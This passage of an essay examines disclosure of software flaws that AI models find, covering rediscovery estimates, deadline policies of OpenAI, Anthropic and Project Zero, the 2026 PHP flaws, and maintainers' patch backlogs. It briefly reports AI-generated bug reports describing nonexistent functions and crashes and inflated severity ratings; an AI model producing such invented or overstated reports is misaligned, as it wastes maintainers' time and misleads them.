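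Otto's case shows how little skill some discoveries now require. It doesn't show rediscovery, since there is no sign that anyone else had found this flaw. It could even suggest that rediscovery will be less common. Otto got advice from one of the models to choose something popular but less closely examined than Linux. If thousands of newcomers follow similar advice, they will spread out over a vast number of plugins and small projects, and more searchers lead to more rediscovery only if they search the same software.

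The chance of rediscovery therefore depends on the chance that somebody else searches the program and the chance that the search finds the flaw. Benchmarks measure the second. In one part of CyberGym, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the source code of programs with known flaws but no description of what to look for, and allowed it at most 100 steps per attempt. It reproduced five, or 3.5%, of the 142 flaws that had become public after its training data ended. Newer agents reached most of MobileCybench's reference flaws, though in a much smaller set of programs. Neither benchmark measures how often attackers search a given program, but searching now takes so few resources that they presumably search widely used software often.

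### What the overlap between two models implies

When two models search the same software, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are to find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

In the open-ended search by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 found 22 flaws, among them four of GPT-4.1's seven, or 57%. If those seven were a fair sample of everything the two models could find, then GPT-5 found 57% of the total, and the total is

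7 × 22 / 4 ≈ 38.

That would leave about 13 flaws that neither model found. The numbers are so small that one more shared flaw would lower the estimated total to 31, and one fewer would raise it to 51.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes independence, meaning that one model's success with a flaw doesn't make the other's more likely. But both models came from OpenAI, ran in the same agent software and probably learned from much of the same code. Both will also do best on the easy flaws. These similarities inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

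An invented example shows how much the overlap can understate the number of flaws. Suppose the projects contain 10 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. The weaker model finds half of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones, seven in all. The stronger model finds 70% of the easy flaws and 15% of the hard ones, 22 in all. On average, they have 3.8 flaws in common, almost all of them easy. These results closely match the real ones, yet the pool holds 110 flaws instead of 38. So we can't tell from the observed overlap whether the two models together found most of the flaws or less than a quarter of them.

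The overlap is also lopsided. The stronger model found more than half of the weaker model's flaws, while the weaker model found only four of the stronger one's 22. This matters for tests before a model's release, when few outsiders have anything as good. A flaw that took the new model's full ability to find may stay hidden from them until comparable models become widely available. An evaluator who used today's public models to estimate the risk of rediscovery would therefore underestimate it.

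Better models also make it less likely that repairs will ever eliminate all the flaws in a program. Fixing everything that GPT-4.1 could find would have left 18 of the flaws that GPT-5 found. Repair can still make a program safer against models of a given strength, but the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured may not continue as the searchers improve.

### From a yearly rate to a few weeks

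The pre-AI rediscovery rates made it seem safe to keep a flaw private for a few months. Suppose a flaw has a 15% chance of rediscovery within a year, slightly above the average that Herr and colleagues found. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery within *t* years is 1 − 0.85ᵗ, or about 4% in 90 days and 1% in 30 days.

If AI made the daily risk ten times as high, the chance would be about 13% within 30 days, 33% within 90 days, and 80% within a year. Waiting 90 days instead of 30 would then add about twenty percentage points, compared with less than three at the old risk. The factor of ten is only an illustration, not an estimate.

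The assumption of a constant daily risk is also doubtful. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were rediscovered within a month, about eight times what a constant risk would give for the same yearly total. Some of this clustering comes from the method, since later rediscoveries go unrecorded once a fix is out. But some is probably real, because whatever led the first finder to a flaw, such as a new tool or a recent change to the code, is likely to lead others there at about the same time. A new AI model that many people start using in the same week would have this effect too.

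The second premise looks sound for flaws that widely available models can find, at least in popular software that many people have reason to search. It is weaker for flaws that only an unreleased model can find, although those also become easier for others to find over time. None of these sources measures how often the second finder is an attacker, and Rescorla's rule depends on that as much as on the rate of rediscovery. If AI also helps attackers work out a flaw from its published fix, the harm done in the public phase rises along with *p*, so faster rediscovery alone would not be enough to justify reporting.

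## Whom to tell, and how long to wait before publishing

The third premise is that reports can reach the people able to fix a flaw before word of it leaks. For most flaws found in evaluations, the right recipient is easy to find. For example, a flaw in V8 goes to Google, and one in QuickJS goes to its maintainers. But about three in ten reports under Anthropic's routine got no answer, though some were presumably too recent for a reply. Evaluators therefore need a rule for recipients who are silent or slow, and most finders use a deadline.

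### What a deadline does

A finder who sets a deadline promises to publish the flaw on a certain date whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This gives a vendor with many other problems a reason to deal with this one. If the vendor misses the date, though, attackers learn of a flaw that users cannot yet patch.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has years of data on how vendors respond to disclosure deadlines. Google (2015) wrote that deadlines appeared to be working, "especially when enforced consistently". Project Zero (2019) later counted 1,927 flaws from the period when vendors could get 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks, and the remaining 60 became public without a fix.

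In the 14 days after day 90, vendors fixed 80% of the 298 flaws that were still open. At their average pace over the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 25%, so the deadline seems to have made them hurry. But many of these vendors were companies like Adobe, with paid security teams, and volunteers may not have the spare time to speed up.

Whether a shorter deadline helps depends on how dangerous a secret flaw is compared with a public one. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws under a 90-day deadline. Vendors fix 96 of them after 60 days on average, and the other four 20 days after the deadline. In total, the flaws spend 6,120 days unfixed and secret, and 80 days unfixed and public.

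Now suppose that under a 30-day deadline vendors fix 80 flaws after 25 days on average and the other 20 flaws 20 days late, as before. That gives 2,600 secret days and 400 public ones. The shorter deadline removes 3,520 secret days and adds 320 public ones, so it reduces harm if a public day is less than 11 times as dangerous as a secret one.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out users who are slow to install a fix, but it shows why finders are now shortening their deadlines. When rediscovery was rare, keeping a flaw secret for another day carried little risk, and the ratio was probably far above 11. The ratio falls if models make rediscovery common, because each day of secrecy then carries more risk.

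### The rules of three finders

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unreachable or not acting diligently, or publication is essential to protect the public or OpenAI itself. OpenAI explained that it expected its models to find more complex bugs, which could take longer to fix properly. Setting no deadline is considerate toward maintainers, but it gives vendors less reason to hurry because they cannot tell when OpenAI might publish without their consent.

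By contrast, Anthropic will shorten its deadline for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. The deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that the old deadline was based on the assumption that fixes "moved at human speed", whereas models can now help write them.

Project Zero announced its own change three days before Anthropic did. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets out a rule called "Full X", under which the team publishes each flaw X days after reporting it. X is 90 now and will drop to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. One reason is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over extensions or whether a flaw counts as fixed.

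| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for others | 90 days, then 60, then 30 |
| Extra time | As needed | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | None, with rare exceptions |
| Full details | Usually with the vendor's consent | 30 days after a patch | At the deadline |
| Flaw already under attack | May publish | 7 days, plus 7 on request | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
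| No reply | May publish or tell a third party | Outside coordinator after 15 days | Deadline still applies |

Anthropic and Project Zero differ most over what should happen after a patch. Under the rule that Willis (2021) introduced, Project Zero also waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches a flaw on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. Under the new rule, the same vendor's users get 43 days between patch and publication while the limit is 90 days, and 13 days once the limit is 60. When the limit is 30 days, attackers will have the details 17 days before the patch exists. To give users a month to install a patch under the 60-day limit, a vendor has to finish it by day 30.

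Silvanovich favors dropping the wait, arguing that attackers using AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so holding back the details creates a "false sense of secrecy". If Silvanovich is right about attackers, Anthropic's 30-day wait mostly withholds information from defenders. It may still slow down less capable attackers, who would benefit from a ready explanation.

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Bugcrowd figures obtained by Herr and colleagues suggest that people rediscover the most severe flaws somewhat less often. But a severe flaw does more damage if someone finds it, which seems reason enough to press harder for a fix. A weakness of Anthropic's approach is that the company generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so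 a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as medium.

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive the most reports from it about shortening its deadline. Their main fear was that an immediate cut would expose users while vendors were still speeding up their processes. They also expected to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones that came without a deadline. Another concern was that some vendors might decide they could never meet the date and stop trying. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for lowering the limit in steps. The concern about priorities applies to any evaluator with a strict deadline, because the deadline leads vendors to prioritize the flaws that evaluator reported, even if others matter more.

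Anthropic's record suggests that strict deadlines are hard to keep. It still holds reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that are past its 90-day deadline, and it has given the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic was probably right not to publish them as soon as the 90 days ended, but maintainers may now expect the same leniency when they miss the new 30-day deadline.

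The policies also differ in scope. Anthropic's covers commercial software only if Anthropic is authorized to examine it. OpenAI's does not have this condition, and it includes flaws that its staff come across while using a product.

### The PHP flaws of 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could let an attacker without a password run code on a server under the right conditions. They were found through deliberate searches rather than a capability evaluation, but an evaluator who found something similar would face the same choices.

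Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the flaws to a 2024 security audit. The PHP security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Some options would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code, so work on it stalled and restarted for months.

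On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the two flaws. Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that connects security researchers with open-source maintainers. The security firm Wiz independently found and reported both, and OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also found them in audits of PHP. These reports made the danger clear, and the PHP Foundation's security staff made fixing the flaws their top priority.

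According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition did the work over the next two months. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections for the day of disclosure. Distributors, which package PHP for their own users, received the patch early so that they could be ready too. Close to 100 vendors were eventually involved, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The coalition planned to publish on October 22.

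The secrecy broke down in the last week:

- On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secured builds of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same issue that night with an AI model and a basic prompt.
- On October 17, Chainguard received the full details and began helping to test the fixes. At about the same time, four days before the patches, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
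- On October 19, rumors appeared on social media. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Copies spread after Calif deleted it, and the PHP Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack.
- On October 21, at 07:41 UTC, Chainguard published builds containing the fix. PHP's official release followed at 14:00 UTC, a day ahead of plan.

A forum user also broke the embargo by accident and later told Tom's Hardware they hadn't known of any restrictions (*Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). One of PHP's volunteers pushed the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

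Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that governments from the United States to Japan told companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites down. Hundreds of sites went offline, including some of Wikipedia's services.

Cloudflare saw attempted attacks on the day of the release, and two days later *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) described a surge. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported that by October 26 attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation. By November 19, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Slashdot, 2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" but gave no count of victims.

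The repair was also incomplete. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap left by one of the October fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another of the seven had become public two days after the October release, about four weeks before an official fix was available (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

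PHP's release came 71 days after Calif's report. A 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public on September 10, and a 60-day one on October 10. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved the first date only to September 24. On any of these dates, the operators of most of the world's websites would have had no release to install when the flaws became public. Anthropic and Project Zero could both have made an exception, since Anthropic allows them for unusually complex repairs and Project Zero has granted them for hardware flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown. A 30-day deadline is a reasonable default, but evaluators will need such exceptions for software like PHP.

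The 2024 audit shows the risk of setting no deadline, since about two years passed without a fix. However, the maintainers finally acted because of evidence that the flaw was dangerous, so demonstrating the harm in a report may do more to get a flaw fixed than setting a deadline.

### Early notice and leaks

OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the PHP case for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

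1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point advanced models at the fix to look for ways around it.
2. A few affected organizations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
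5. After the release, responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Who hears about a flaw early depends on whether an organization protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, and the maintainers have the final say. Participants revisit the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public code change reveals it, or the repair stalls.

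The obvious danger is that a secret shared with many organizations will get out. If each of *n* organizations independently has a chance *r* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is 1%, telling 10 organizations creates a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 100 creates a 63% chance. The benefit grows more slowly, because a company like Cloudflare can shield a great many sites with one filter, while the hundredth distributor on the list may serve very few users.

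The formula treats all leaks as equally bad, but the harm depends on when they happen. A leak in August would have exposed PHP's users for up to two months while the maintainers worked on a fix. Because of the October leak, the maintainers lost one day of their schedule and a good deal of sleep. Telling most organizations only in the fourth stage, when the fix is ready, makes an early leak less likely, even if it doesn't reduce the chance of a late one.

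Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, called the process a model in some ways until it broke down "at the moment of truth". That seems fair, but telling fewer people would not have prevented the worst leak. Calif, which published the video, already knew about the flaws because it had reported them. One of the original researchers also gave Chainguard its hint.

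The hint itself is more worrying because, if Lorenc's account is right, a company that knew only that something was coming in PHP could find the flaw in one night. OpenAI likewise warns that even limited details can give a flaw away. This raises doubts about a practice that Project Zero began on trial in July 2025, of publishing the names of the vendor and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice lets those who depend on the product prepare for a fix. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the idea even then. Such a notice reveals little about a product that Project Zero examines all the time, but if it names a small project that nobody was looking at, attackers learn where to point a model. Evaluators should therefore not publish such notices for small projects like these.

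In a large circle, one member can also end the secrecy for all the others, as Chainguard did with its early release. Lorenc said the flaw was easy to find, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Adermann disputes the last reason, saying the vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaw. The PHP Foundation says it knew of no working attack when it released the fix. Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would survive, because someone is always probing.

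Lorenc's first reason is the strongest, since attackers with the same models could have found the flaw as easily. But it was a reason for everyone to release at once. By going first, Chainguard protected the users of its builds but gave attackers six hours to study the fix while everyone else waited. Lorenc says the coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without consulting the PHP team. OpenAI's plan lists exploitation as a reason to revisit the schedule, and it would help if the participants agreed beforehand on what counts as exploitation and who decides.

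Wide early notice was probably still worth it for PHP. The fix was useless to server operators until someone packaged it, and the PHP Foundation says packaging was still under way when the rumors started. Without early notice, distributors would have started packaging after the flaw was public. Few flaws found in evaluations need such wide notice, because most affect a single project that can release its own fix. For those, the evaluator should tell only the maintainer, and the third premise is then fairly safe as long as the maintainer answers.

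### Flaws with no quick fix

All of these rules depend on someone being able to write a fix within weeks. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In these cases it agrees on a timeline with the vendor. Flaws in cryptography can be even harder to handle, because there may be no single vendor to set a timeline with.

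For cryptographic flaws, the decision to publish is easiest when nobody uses the scheme yet. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who signed a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, halving would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Publication exposed no users, because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

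A 30-day deadline makes little sense for a weakness in cryptography already in use, because no recipient could meet it. The same algorithm may be built into thousands of products, and replacing it can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to decrypt them, so a later repair does not protect messages sent before it.

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, asked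 them to pause such research, but the statement did not announce a pause.

Secrecy is easier to defend in this case, since publishing the methods would help attackers long before users could switch to something else. But it helps only until others find the same weaknesses. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which many governments and companies could afford. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

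A sensible compromise would be to give the bodies that set cryptographic standards full details early, and to tell the public which algorithms to stop using before explaining why. The PHP case shows the risk, because attackers also learn from the warning which algorithm to study. Still, users cannot start replacing an algorithm until they know it is weak, and replacing it takes far longer than any disclosure window.

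### Governments that keep flaws

Telling a government about a flaw carries a risk that telling a vendor does not, because some agencies want flaws for their own use. In the United States, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a board from several agencies weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military work against the danger to the software's users. The board considers, among other things, how likely others are to find the flaw. It reconsiders each decision to keep a flaw secret every year. The NSA, which has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, runs the board's secretariat.

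Outsiders cannot judge how well this works. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (2025), the journalist Kim Zetter noted that ten of the 39 flaws had been through the process in earlier years, which suggests that agencies had withheld them for a time. The government did not say how many others it was withholding.

A government that keeps a flaw secret can also lose control of it. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had exploited the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack for more than five years before someone stole the agency's tool and published it. The case for keeping flaws secret also weakens as it becomes more common for others to find the same ones.

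Evaluators still have reasons to involve governments. Some work with government institutes, and others may need help warning operators, as in the PHP case. OpenAI's policy lets it tell CISA and similar bodies, which exist to pass on such warnings, "in addition to, or instead of," the vendor. A routine is safer if it also tells the vendor whenever there is one. An agency that learns of a flaw at the same time as the vendor can exploit it only until users install the fix. If only the agency is told, it can try to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

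Evaluators should not sign agreements that give a government the power to block or delay a report to the vendor. The classified benchmarking that the 2026 US order calls for is the hardest case, because officials may learn of a flaw first and the evaluator may not be allowed to tell the vendor. If the order's clearinghouse is to help with repairs, it needs a rule that flaws found in those tests go to the vendor by default.

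## Whether maintainers can check and fix what is reported

A maintainer has to check each report, and then someone has to write and test a fix. The fourth premise is that this work gets done and that someone pays for it. The best evidence on whether it gets done comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its public dashboard tracks what happened to those findings.

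### From candidates to patches

Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produce as a candidate. By November 2, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had then gone to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, and many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. The rest of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. In all, 680 projects received an average of seven to eight reports each. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports and patched 12% of the flaws.

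The patched share was only about half as large in May:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace until then. The backlog has grown since. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day, while Anthropic and the firms reported 21 a day and maintainers patched three.

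The patched share is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on how recent the reports are. If Anthropic sends 1,000 reports the day before it updates the dashboard, the share drops even though no maintainer has slowed down. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this as one reason for the low number of patches in May, when most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline.

Only part of the gap in November can be due to recent reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those 1,596 reports, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself, using Claude.

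Other flaws may never get a patch. A bug can be real but fall outside a project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to resist), or be in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic counts such a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms it, even if the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it.

Anthropic's other explanation in May was that maintainers were overloaded. Several had said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked the company to slow down. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, or 14%, compared with 6% overall, so they may have been patching the worst flaws first.

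### Two criticisms of the record

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the small number of patches "weird", suspected that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but it could publish how many of each month's reports maintainers had patched so far. Those figures would show whether maintainers were catching up, and would not help attackers.

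In November, Garrity's employer VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reported that Anthropic had marked only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the number of duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. Garrity called this "a staggering failure".

Part of this criticism seems to rest on a misreading. The 217 fixes come from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings whose details stay hidden until their disclosure window closes. The dashboard's count, which also includes fixes whose details are still secret, rose from 421 patches in early September to 629 in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, likewise concluded that Anthropic's figures support only some of VulnCheck's criticism, and added that the ledger omits flaws that partners such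 as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

VulnCheck also took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But the ledger counts a finding as a duplicate when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is little evidence of rediscovery. It does suggest a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic says it had already reported many of these repeats. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. By November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, Anthropic counted 3,225. About a third of the unverified reports therefore appear to have been repeats or mistakes that maintainers had to spend time on.

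VulnCheck's evidence about severity is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Ratings that mark nine in ten findings as urgent do little to help a maintainer with a long queue decide what to read first.

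### What it costs to check a report

If a share *h* of reports describe real flaws, a maintainer has to read 1/*h* reports on average to find one. That is 50 reports if one in 50 is real, and about 1.06 at the 94% rate that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic.

Low hit rates were a familiar problem in 2025, when many AI-generated reports were invented. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes an invented report in which the supposedly flawed function didn't exist and the crash never happened. He found that by 2026 reports were usually accurate about the code, but models were still weak at judging whether a bug mattered for security.

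Anthropic's 94% is the share of reviewed findings that were real bugs. Anthropic chose which findings to review and favored those that looked most serious, so the share may be lower among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates. Maintainers also need to know whether a real bug is a vulnerability, which the 94% does not measure.

How much this distinction matters became clear in November, when curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had joined. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

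| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these reports proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to Anthropic's 94%. But only 11% identified a vulnerability, so the maintainers read nine reports for each vulnerability identified. That share would presumably have been higher under curl's old rules, because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

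More accurate reports can also increase a maintainer's total workload. Suppose it takes half an hour to dismiss an invented report and six hours to assess a real bug. If one report in 50 is real, a batch of 50 takes 30.5 hours and yields one real bug. If 94% are real, the batch takes 283.5 hours and yields 47. The time spent per real bug falls by four-fifths, but the maintainer has about nine times as much work. These times are hypothetical, though Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer.

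Maintainers also can't simply ignore accurate reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that refusing to look at real flaws because a model found them would betray curl's users. Some of curl's developers also sell support, so they have a contractual duty to keep curl secure.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of larger projects were under the most pressure. They now rank burnout as their top concern. This is a problem for a patching routine, because flaws in large projects endanger the most people.

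Finders can take over much of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This shifts some of the work from volunteers to a large company.

### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how many flaws a well-staffed project can fix. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in total for that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

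After fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported in February, Mozilla built its own search system on its existing tools for testing Firefox with random inputs. Mozilla told the model to prove each suspected flaw with a test case that engineers could run. It had tried AI code audits before, but false alarms made them impractical until the models could run such tests. The system also removed duplicates, tracked each flaw and connected with the process for releasing fixes. The team adjusted it repeatedly with the Firefox engineers who received the bugs.

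Mozilla also saved a lot of time by not investigating whether each flaw was exploitable in practice. If a test case produced a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumed that an attacker could use the flaw, and fixed it. This approach makes sense only for a project that has the capacity to fix flaws that might have turned out to be harmless.

Even with these tools, Mozilla needed many people. More than 100 contributed code, and others tested fixes or managed releases. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned other teams in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that they "may need to reprioritize everything else". A project with two volunteers can copy Mozilla's test cases, but it has nobody to move from other work to fixing bugs.

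Mozilla was also searching its own code, so it could look for flaws at a rate its engineers could handle. Companies used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Maintainers who get reports from outside have to learn about each flaw from a stranger, and they often fix it in their spare time.

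### Whether AI can write the fixes

If models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, models could write the fixes too. In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which makes a password manager, published a large test of this idea, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six were too recent to be in the models' training data, and their official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths.

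In some runs a model wrote a patch in one go, in others it could check its patch with a test and try again, and in others it explored freely. The team wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about its cause or how to fix it. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, 6,480 in total. The team excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. The two models graded the patches, and the team averaged their grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down the failures:

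| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new flaw | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new flaw | 2.2% |

Wrong information in the prompt explains only part of this. Even when all the guidance was correct, the rate of clean fixes was 31%, compared with 15% when it was wrong. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known route to the dangerous code without making that code safe, so an attacker might find another route.

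Such patches are cheap to generate. At $2 to $3 per attempt and a success rate of 26%, a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11. Recognizing a clean fix is harder, because a reviewer who checks the patches one by one will see about three bad ones for every clean one, and many of the bad ones pass the obvious test. A maintainer who receives a batch of AI patches therefore has to sort the good from the bad, as with a batch of AI bug reports.

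The 26% probably understates what current models can do. The researchers deliberately chose flaws with complex repairs, whereas Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once maintainers have confirmed a flaw. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its constraints may have limited the models' performance. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out stronger models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

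A smaller evaluation, *cve bench* (giovannigatti, 2026), found a higher success rate. Five models tried to repair 20 real flaws, and the best succeeded half the time. Five of the tests used for grading initially rejected valid repairs, and correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points. Even an automated test can misjudge a fix if its author expected only one solution.

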